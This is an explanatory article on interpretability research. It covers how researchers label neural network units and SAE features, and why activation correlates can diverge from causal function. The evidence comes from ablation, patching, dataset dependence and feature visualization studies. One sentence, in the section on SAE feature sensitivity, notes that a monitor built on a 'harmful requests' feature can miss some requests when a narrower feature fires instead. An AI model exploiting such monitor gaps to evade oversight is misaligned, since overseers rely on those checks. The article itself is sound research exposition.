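# What a neural network unit responds to and what it does: activation correlates and causal function

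## What does it mean to say what a unit does?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small components. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks call a component a unit if they can measure its value. The unit is usually a neuron. In a convolutional network, the classic design for image recognition, it may be a channel, which applies one pattern detector at every position in the picture. In a language model, it is often a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input, and a unit "fires" when its activation is high.

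Training produces these units without labels, and researchers later add labels such as "face neuron" or "plant feature". Such a label usually rests on an activation correlate, a property of inputs that goes together with high activation of the unit. Readers tend to take the label as a stronger claim about the unit's causal function, which is the difference its activation makes to later computation and to the output. A unit can have the correlate without the function that the label suggests, and it can also have a large causal effect when no one can name a correlate for it.

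### One neuron, three questions

A neuron does very little arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $f$ keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the inputs (1, 0) give an activation of 1, and the inputs (1, 1) give 0. The neuron passes its activation to later components through outgoing weights. If one of these weights is 3, an activation of 1 adds 3 to the receiving component's sum. If the weight is 0, the neuron adds nothing to that sum, whatever its activation.

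A neuron's incoming weights, together with everything before them, determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights, together with everything after them, determine what its firing does. Training adjusts both sets of weights, but the network's arithmetic doesn't require them to relate to the same concept.

We can ask three different questions about a unit: what makes it fire, what information its activation carries, and what its activation changes downstream. Suppose a neuron fires on snow. In a photo collection where huskies mostly stand in snow and other dogs mostly don't, its activation also carries information about huskies, since someone who saw only the activation could guess the breed better than chance. If the huskies were photographed on beaches instead, the activation would no longer carry that information, although the neuron would still fire on snow. Downstream, the network may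 use the activation to recognize ski slopes but not dogs.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but nobody would infer "war" from the business sentences alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats explaining a unit's inputs and explaining its outputs as different problems, which may need different methods.

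To learn what an activation changes, researchers change it and run the network again. They have three main ways of doing so.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice of replacement matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, recounts an example from the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When a group of 18 neurons is removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 0.91.

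Activation patching runs the network on one input while setting a unit to the value it takes on another. Yavuz ran smaller models on two-step riddles of this kind, setting 12 chosen neurons to the values they take when the model is given only the riddle's first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Qwen3-1.7B then began its answer with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 9 of 11 riddles.

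Steering raises or lowers a unit, or a direction that combines many units, to push the output one way. The simplest form adds a fixed amount to one neuron's activation at every word fragment of the prompt and reply, without changing the network's weights. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) uses this form to shift investment bias in language models.

Recording activations alone can't show whether a unit affects the output. The husky in the picture influences both the unit's activation and the network's answer, so the two are correlated whether or not the unit affects the answer. An experimenter can remove this confound by holding the input fixed and setting the unit's activation directly. Any change in the output must then result from the change to that unit.

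### Four units and a husky

A network small enough to check by hand shows how far the record of activations and the results of interventions can diverge. Its job is to report whether a picture shows a husky. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Units $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ all equal $h$, and $u_4$ is always 0.1. The output is

$$y = \min(1,\ u_2 + u_3) + 10\,u_4 - 1$$

and a value above 0.5 means "husky". On a husky picture the intact network gives min(1, 2) + 1 − 1 = 1. On any other picture it gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Both answers are right. Setting units to zero has these effects:

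| Units set to zero | Output with a husky | Output without | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | always right |
| $u_1$ | 1 | 0 | always right |
| $u_2$ | 1 | 0 | always right |
| $u_3$ | 1 | 0 | always right |
| $u_2$ and $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | misses every husky |
| $u_4$ | 0 | −1 | misses every husky |

$u_1$ detects huskies perfectly, but removing it does nothing because the formula for the output does not contain it. Removing $u_2$ also does nothing, because the sum $u_2 + u_3$ is capped at 1 and $u_3$ reaches that cap alone. Removing both $u_2$ and $u_3$ leaves an output that no longer depends on whether a husky is present. The contribution of $u_4$, 10 × 0.1, exactly cancels the −1 at the end of the formula, so removing it lowers every output by one, below the threshold.

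Nobody could have predicted the table by studying the activations. $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ have identical activations on every picture, so any statistic computed from those activations (the strongest examples, the correlation with the label, the accuracy of the unit as a detector) is the same for all three. The activation of $u_4$ is constant, so it doesn't correlate with anything.

Ablating one unit at a time does not settle the matter either, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ both appear useless under that test. Patching distinguishes them. If we run the network on a picture of a cat but set $u_2$ to the value it has on a husky picture, the output becomes min(1, 1 + 0) + 1 − 1 = 1, which classifies the picture as a husky. Patching $u_1$ in the same way leaves the output at 0.

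$u_4$ can mislead in the opposite way. It sets the level that the evidence has to reach but carries no evidence itself. Its value is the same in every picture, so patching it from another picture has no effect. Steering it from 0.1 up to 0.2 makes the network output "husky" for every picture, so an experimenter who tried only that might well label it the husky unit.

In this example, we can read the unit's effect from the formula without running experiments. But in a network with dozens of layers, a unit affects the output along a vast number of paths, through nonlinearities whose behaviour depends on what the other units are doing. The practical way to add up these effects is to run the altered network.

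*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports something very like $u_4$ in a real language model, LLaMA2-7B. In a middle layer, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers inspected are far larger than the rest. The largest is about 2,000, while the median is 0.2. These numbers are entries in the running total that each layer reads and adds to, rather than neurons. The very large ones occur at the opening word and the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly vary from text to text. When the researchers set them to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model lost its ability to predict ordinary text. When they set them to their averages instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized entries did no harm.

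Yavuz found the same pattern in neurons. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Giving the 12 neurons the values they take on *other* capital questions, however, changed almost nothing, because those values are nearly constant. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they hold information specific to any one capital, such as Paris.

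The riddle experiments showed redundancy like that between $u_2$ and $u_3$. For the riddles where patching the 12 neurons flipped the answer, Yavuz looked for two non-overlapping subsets of those neurons that could each flip the answer alone. Such pairs existed for 3 of 10 riddles in Qwen3-1.7B and for 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

### From selective cells to concept neurons

The habit of describing a cell by the stimulus that excites it comes from neuroscience. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats while shining spots and slits of light into their eyes. One cell responded strongly to a vertical slit and not at all to a horizontal one. They explained this by the layout of the cell's receptive field, the patch of the retina from which light can influence the cell. Light excites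 this cell in a central strip of the field and inhibits it in the flanks on either side. A vertical slit fills the strip, while a horizontal one also falls on the flanks. This explains what makes the cell fire, but not what the rest of the brain does with the firing. Hubel and Wiesel hoped that comparing responses along the visual pathway would reveal the part each stage plays in perception.

If some cells respond most strongly to edges, cells further along might respond most strongly to whole objects or people. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the best-known version of this idea to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture. A fictional surgeon cuts out the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost the concept of his own, and the surgeon moves on to "grandmother cells". The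 joke describes an ablation, but the serious research that followed mostly recorded responses. Barwich objects that the grandmother cell described without explaining, because nobody had tied it to a mechanism. Horace Barlow had nonetheless used causal language as early as 1972, when he proposed that perceptions are "caused by the activity of a rather small number of neurons" (quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*).

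The most famous candidate came from recordings in epilepsy patients. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* reports that the cell fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people and places. Even the label "Jennifer Aniston cell" was doubtful. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the cell did not fire when Aniston appeared beside Brad Pitt, and that it responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, when Aniston was not in the picture.

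Neuroscientists have sometimes found that silencing a brain area has no measurable effect on a behavior that its activity predicts. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and recorded from two brain areas, LIP and MT. They scored how well a cell's firing predicted the animal's choice beyond what the stimulus explained, with 0.5 as chance. LIP cells averaged 0.70 and MT cells 0.54. Silencing MT with a drug cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their judgments. Such a mismatch can arise if the choice signal reaches a cell as feedback after other cells have formed the decision, a possibility that Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) discuss in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related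 activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*.

On that evidence LIP resembles $u_1$. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* that it is closer to $u_2$. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and in the first hundred trials afterwards all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions the bias had nearly vanished by 500 trials, although the cells were still silent, which implies that other tissue had taken over. As they put it, "causation does not imply necessity". An artificial network with fixed weights cannot relearn during a test as a monkey can, but it can contain a duplicate from the start, as the husky network does.

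Researchers studying artificial networks adopted both the hope and the methods. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took inspiration from the grandmother neuron and trained a network on 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube. The neuron that best detected faces told them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The images that excited this neuron most were faces, and so was an image synthesized to excite it as much as possible. The researchers concluded that it "indeed learns the concept of faces", though all of this evidence concerns what makes the neuron fire.

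Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe how receptive-field analysis and ablation came from neuroscience to the study of artificial networks. They note that artificial networks have a great advantage for this work, because an experimenter can silence any neuron and measure every other one. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that claims about single units nevertheless went further than such tests supported. Freiesleben describes a widespread narrative in machine learning that networks learn human concepts and store them in individual units, and names Chris Olah and colleagues as perhaps its strongest proponents. On Freiesleben's definition, a unit represents a concept only if it fires along with the concept and removing or manipulating the unit disturbs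 the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben judges the evidence that single units meet both conditions to be very weak.

Intervention experiments have since restored some confidence in studying single neurons. Many researchers had switched from neurons in language models to SAE features because they found neurons too muddled to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that, with a better method for picking out the relevant neurons, about as few neurons as SAE features are enough to account for a behaviour. Around a hundred neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons handle single steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and steering those sets changes the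 model's answer.

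## How much do a unit's strongest examples say about it?

Researchers usually label a unit by running the network on a large collection of pictures or sentences, ranking the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and looking at the first few. If most of the top pictures contain a lamp, they label the unit "lamp". Language models can now examine the inputs and write the label, but according to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), most methods still derive the label from these top-activating examples.

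In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call looking at a unit's strongest examples the simplest way to find out what makes it activate. They also warn that the evidence is correlational and treat the resulting label as a hypothesis to test. In practice, the label can be wrong even about what makes the unit activate, which is a separate question from what its activation changes.

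### The top is a small part of the effect

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect falls on its strongest examples. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero (the units here are channels) and recorded how the network's answer to each picture changed. The impact of unit $k$ on picture $x$ is

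$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

Here $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x)$ is the difference the unit makes to whether the answer is right, as a fraction of all the network's right answers. $\Delta L_k(x)$ is the difference it makes to the loss, the penalty for giving the true class a low probability, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means that the unit helps. Top Impact is then the share of a unit's total impact that falls on the fraction $\beta$ of pictures with the highest activation:

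$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}$$

$D$ is the set of pictures and $x_{(i)}$ is the one with the $i$-th highest activation. If every picture counted equally, the top tenth would carry a tenth of the impact. The averages over all units were:

| Pictures with the highest activation | Share of all pictures | Share of the unit's impact |
|---|---|---|
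| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

The top two rows match the number of pictures used by two popular labelling methods, 15 for MILAN and 100 for CLIP-Dissect. The top 15 pictures account for nearly nine times as much of the effect as they would if it were spread evenly across all pictures, but they are so few that the rest still account for more than 99.7% of it. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top tenth of pictures accounts for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

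These figures probably overstate how much a unit helps on inputs that activate it more weakly. The formula sums absolute values, so tiny effects in the wrong direction count as much as equally tiny effects in the right one, and thousands of them add up. Part of the measured effect may also come from removing a constant contribution, as with $u_4$ in the husky network.

Inputs that activate a unit weakly can be of a different kind from those that activate it strongly. Neuron 136, in the last group of layers, fires most strongly for snow and skiing. At lower activations it fires for dogs and dog-like animals, which a label based on the pictures with the highest activations leaves out. Neuron 140 fires for birds at all strengths, but the type of bird varies with the strength.

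Oikarinen and Weng address this problem by describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations on all the pictures. For neuron 136, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They tested these descriptions by using them to predict activations on new pictures. In the last group of layers, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three earlier methods. A correlation of 0.38 still leaves much of the variation in these units' activations unexplained.

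### A different dataset, a different label

A ranking can only include inputs from the dataset it was drawn from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered by accident how much this matters when they tried to confirm their labels on a second dataset. BERT is an early language model whose final layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the paper treats each number as a neuron.

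Researchers ranked 164,246 questions from Quora by the activation of neuron 221. The top ones asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". When they ranked passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of bags and pockets, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a simple label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated, even though the network was the same throughout.

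To see how common this was, they picked 25 neurons at random and made 33 random directions, each an arbitrary weighted mixture of the 768 numbers. They ranked sentences from four collections, 624,712 in all, by each neuron and each direction. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a ranking or was a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 82% of the random directions' sets, but in only 14% of the random draws. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

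The patterns were real in that the top sentences did resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Its 768 numbers are like coordinates on a map, where sentences with similar content lie close together. Each neuron corresponds to a direction on the map, and its top examples are the sentences that lie furthest in that direction. Each collection occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell from the coordinates which collection a sentence came from. The Quora questions furthest in a given direction therefore lie in a different part of the map from the lines of fiction furthest in the same direction. Because nearby sentences have similar content, those at the edge of a region tend to share a topic whichever direction we choose, so the topic need not have anything to do with the neuron's direction.

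Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction.

Neurons did no better than random mixtures in this study, which casts doubt on treating a clear pattern as a sign that a unit is meaningful. But BERT's 768 numbers are entries in the running total that each layer adds to, and such entries may be unusually poor candidates for meaningful units. In an image model with a similar design, Oikarinen and Weng found these entries much harder to describe than the neurons inside the layers. Predictions based on their descriptions had a correlation of 0.15 with the entries' actual values and 0.35 with the neurons' activations. Labels for ordinary neurons may well transfer better between datasets than the label of neuron 221 did.

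Bolukbasi and colleagues split each of four datasets into five bands by a BERT neuron's activation and counted common words in each band. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend was steady in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. A few relationships between neurons and words therefore seem to hold whatever the dataset, but most depend on the dataset. The researchers did not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless, but they advised testing a label on several datasets.

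Features from sparse autoencoders need the same check. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues examined an autoencoder with 131,000 features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). On 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) of one web corpus, 15% of the features never fired, so they had no top examples. On a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

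Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the scores that researchers use to decide which features have good labels. One language model writes a label from a feature's examples, and another scores the label by using it to predict where the feature fires. When they switched from one general web corpus to another, the two lists of top ten features on one common measure overlapped less than chance would predict. They point out that a feature that scores differently on encyclopedia articles and on program code may simply be specialized, but that can't easily explain a difference between two broad samples of the web. Drawing a new random sample of examples from the same corpus also reshuffled the top ten on most measures.

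How large would a dataset have to be to settle on a label? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as a statistical estimate. The method compares a unit with every concept on a list and picks the concept with the highest similarity, but it measures similarity on a sample of $n$ pictures. Suppose that similarity means accuracy, the share of pictures on which "the unit fires" and "the concept is present" agree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every concept on a list of $m$ is then within

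$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.023, which is fairly tight. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts, because a unit that never fires is 99.9% accurate about something that appears in one picture in a thousand. A common alternative is the probability that a picture with the concept activates the unit more than a picture without it. For a concept with frequency $\rho$, the margin for this measure is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. At one picture in a thousand it comes to 0.73, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. Ten thousand pictures contain about ten examples of such a concept, so the guarantee is practically empty.

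Yan and colleagues suggest resampling the pictures many times, labelling the unit each time, and reporting a set of possible concepts, which conveys the uncertainty better than a single word. This helps when there are too few examples, but the problem with neuron 221 was that its examples were the wrong ones. The theory assumes that the sample comes from the population we care about, and resampling a set of Quora questions can't add lines from novels to it.

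### Hits without misses

If nearly all of the 60 pictures that activate a unit most strongly show monarch butterflies, the unit has high precision at a very high threshold, meaning that a picture that activates it this strongly almost certainly shows a monarch. We can't infer the unit's recall, the share of monarch pictures that activate it, from these examples.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used a criterion from Zhou and colleagues, which counts a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly show the same kind of object. For one unit, 59 of those 60 pictures (98%) showed monarch butterflies. But these were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures that the network classified correctly. The other monarch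 pictures were spread over the whole range of activation, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold would catch more monarchs, but at the level that best separates monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the pictures above the threshold show something else. The figure is so high partly because monarchs are rare. They make up only about one in 580 of the pictures, so even a unit that fired for every monarch and for just 2% of the rest would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. One measure corrects for rarity by taking the share of monarchs above the threshold and subtracting the share of other pictures above it. The unit scored 0.82 out of a possible 1 on this measure, so it clearly carries information about monarchs. Gale and colleagues think that it responds to some unidentified visual features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes,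 and that "detector" is the wrong word for it. They concede that this is partly a question of terminology, but someone who relied on the label would expect the unit to fire when a monarch appears, and it barely responds to many monarchs.

Counting misses is easy when pictures have class labels, but there is usually no list of all the texts that ought to activate a language-model feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used generated texts instead. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 short examples, ten from the top of its activation range and five from the rest, and asked a language model to write ten similar texts. They did not give the model a description of the feature, so a bad description could not affect the results. The sensitivity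 score is the fraction of the new texts on which the feature fires.

They applied this to an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the lookalikes, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the lookalikes were good enough, they mixed generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples. Raters who didn't know which were which then judged how similar each text was to other examples of the feature, and called 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones "indistinguishable" from those examples.

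The problem is worse in larger autoencoders. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is that a narrow feature can take over from a broad one. A "math" feature may not fire on a passage about algebra because a separate "algebra" feature fires instead, and the top examples of the "math" feature would not reveal this gap. The same could happen with a feature for harmful requests, and a monitor built on it would then miss some of them. Average sensitivity across all features may differ from these figures, since the test left out rare features and those that depend on a long stretch of text, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest autoencoder.

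Examples that don't activate a unit can also improve its label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* pairs pictures that activate a neuron with similar pictures that don't, and gives both sets to a model that writes labels. The resulting descriptions are more specific than those written from activating pictures alone, which helps when the original label was too broad. The method can't help much with the features that Tian and colleagues found, because if people can't distinguish the texts that activate a feature from those that don't, there may be no narrower description to find.

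### Where a unit fires and what makes it fire

With pictures, researchers often also mark the part of the image where the unit is most active. In a convolutional network, this is a reasonable guide to what the unit is responding to, at least in early layers, because each activation depends on a small surrounding area. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and let every patch draw on information from all the others, so by the later layers, the activation at one patch can depend on something at the other end of the picture.

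Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The feature, which they call "Despair", has its highest activation on a patch of bare floor. A pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture causes this activation, but only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the highlighted patch might have concluded that the feature responds to floors.

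They found this by computing the feature's effective receptive field, a map of how much each patch contributes to a given activation. The idea is related to the receptive fields Hubel and Wiesel mapped in cats, but each map is specific to one feature and one picture. They start from the activation and work backwards through the network, dividing each component's credit among the components that feed into it.

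This division of credit is only an estimate, so they tested it. They began with a blank image, added patches from the original in the order the map ranked them, and measured how quickly the activation returned. It returned faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. The test is not conclusive, because a half-blank image is an unnatural input. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. In early layers, the location of the activation was almost always a good guide to its cause. In layer 22, it was misleading for about 14% of features, though deciding what counted as misleading took judgment.

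Something similar happens in text. Tian and colleagues trimmed each example to the token where the feature fired and the ten tokens on either side. Many features then stopped firing on their own examples because they depended on text further away.

Han and colleagues call their explanations causal, but these cover only the path from the picture to the feature.

### What strong examples are good for

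Top examples are still useful. They are easy to collect, come from real data, and often suggest ideas that nobody would have had otherwise. They work best for units with high peak activations. *From What to How* (2025) measured how clear a theme each CLIP feature's 20 strongest images shared. The best predictor of clarity was the feature's average activation on its top five images, ahead of its average over the whole dataset and how often it fired. A researcher with thousands of features to examine could reasonably start with those that have the highest top-five averages.

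The simplest safeguard is to also check examples that activate the unit less strongly. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters judged 30 random features from each autoencoder, using each feature's top 20 examples, random examples from lower activation ranges, and an estimate of the feature's direct effect on the model's next word. They generally called a feature interpretable only if all 20 top examples and the weaker ones shared a clear pattern.

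Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top examples were concise and accurate for those examples but didn't cover the rest. When they sampled evenly from ten bands of activation, some labels became so broad that they meant little. For a unit like neuron 136, a single phrase that covers both skiing and dogs is bound to be vague, so it would be better to describe the two activation ranges separately.

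Examples from the middle of a unit's activation range can also reveal an influence that its strongest examples don't show. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In the training pictures the squares tended to be on the left, so the network could partly rely on position. The six pictures that most strongly activated the "square" output were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. But of six random pictures from the middle of the range, three showed other shapes that had partly activated the output because they were on the left.

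They then applied this to a network trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. The original network's accuracy was just 47.8% on the group it handled worst. They clustered pictures from the middle of the range, inspected the clusters by eye and retrained the last layer on a balanced selection. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a similar task, telling land birds from water birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

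All of these were output units, whose intended meaning is known from the start. A middling activation in an output unit means that the network's answer is uncertain, which is why the mistakes are concentrated at these activations. The same activation in a hidden unit need not indicate uncertainty, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden units to future work.

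## Does a synthetic ideal input show what a unit responds to?

Researchers can create an input that strongly activates a unit instead of searching a dataset for one. In this technique, called feature visualization, they start with an image of random noise, and an algorithm changes its pixels a little at a time until the unit activates as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the version that most later studies have tested.

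### Climbing to a maximum

In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to suit the pictures. In feature visualization the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the picture. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists how much the activation would rise for a small increase in each pixel, and then moves every pixel accordingly:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, and the picture has two pixels, each between 0 and 1. At (0.8, 0.2) the activation is 0.4 and the gradient is (2, −1). A step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to (1, 0.1), where the activation is 0.9. The next step leads to (1, 0), where the activation is 1, the maximum for pixels in this range.

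In a deep network, this procedure alone produces something close to static. Olah and colleagues compare the result to an optical illusion for neural networks, with fine, nonsensical patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't occur in real life. Practical methods therefore add constraints. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the picture as it develops, which also discourages real edges. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the picture before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third group searches only among pictures that a generative model trained on real images can produce.

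Olah and colleagues relied mainly on random changes. Over 2,560 steps, they shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also described the picture as a sum of waves rather than as separate pixels, which made the fine patterns less likely to form. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) fixed the strength of every wave, so that the algorithm could only move the waves. This made the method work on larger networks, but *VITAL* (2025) describes the output of current methods as often unrecognizable, with repetitive patterns and artifacts. It tries to improve the output by matching the statistics of the network's responses to real images.

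A synthetic picture made under loose constraints may contain patterns that no camera would record. Tighter constraints make the picture look realistic, but some of its content may then come from the constraints instead of the unit. Olah and colleagues treat the search for dataset examples as the tightest constraint on the same scale.

In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always come with a dog's face, so the top-activating examples for a unit that needs only the eyes are full of faces. An image optimized from scratch to activate the unit need not include the face. According to Olah and colleagues, optimization therefore "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". These are causes of the unit's firing, so even perfect visualizations of $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the husky network would be identical.

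In one of their examples, the synthetic picture for a unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1, had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several pictures at once, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had a texture like fur, which suggested that the unit responded to that texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit fitted this second interpretation, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. The first picture alone would have misled them. However, the penalty can also introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, because it pushes the pictures to differ.

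### A grey square for a noise detector

A maximum can also be untypical of everything else that a unit responds to. Huszár (2017), in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, asks us to imagine a neuron that detects Gaussian noise, the static of an untuned television. In such a picture, each pixel equals a middle grey $\mu$ plus a random amount, which is usually small. Suppose that the neuron's activation rises with the probability density of the picture under this recipe. If we measure brightness in units of the noise's standard deviation and drop a constant, we can write the activation as

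$$a(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

The neuron's activation has a maximum of 0, which it reaches only when every pixel equals $\mu$. Its ideal input is therefore a flat grey square with no noise.

Real noise scores far below this maximum. Each squared difference averages 1, so a noisy picture with 10,000 pixels scores about −5,000, and nearly all such pictures score between −5,200 and −4,800. The grey square is the most probable single picture, but vastly more pictures lie at a distance of about 100 from it, so random draws land there. Huszár compares the distribution to a soap bubble because almost all of it lies in a thin shell away from the centre. If neighbouring pixels vary together, so that the noise forms soft blotches instead of static, the peak can still be the same grey square. Two neurons that detect visibly different kinds of noise would then have identical visualizations.

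The example depends on how the neuron computes its response. A neuron that measured how much neighbouring pixels differ would also fire for static, but not for a grey square. Huszár's example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often maxima mislead in real networks. It does show that when a synthetic picture looks nothing like the photographs that activate a unit, the photographs may still give the right idea of what the unit responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses the grey square to warn against assuming that a visualization is representative of a neuron's behaviour, and adds that an attractive picture can make people feel they understand the neuron, whether or not the picture is accurate.

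### What people learn from the pictures

Experimenters can measure whether visualizations help people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a channel of Inception V1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task about as easy as possible.

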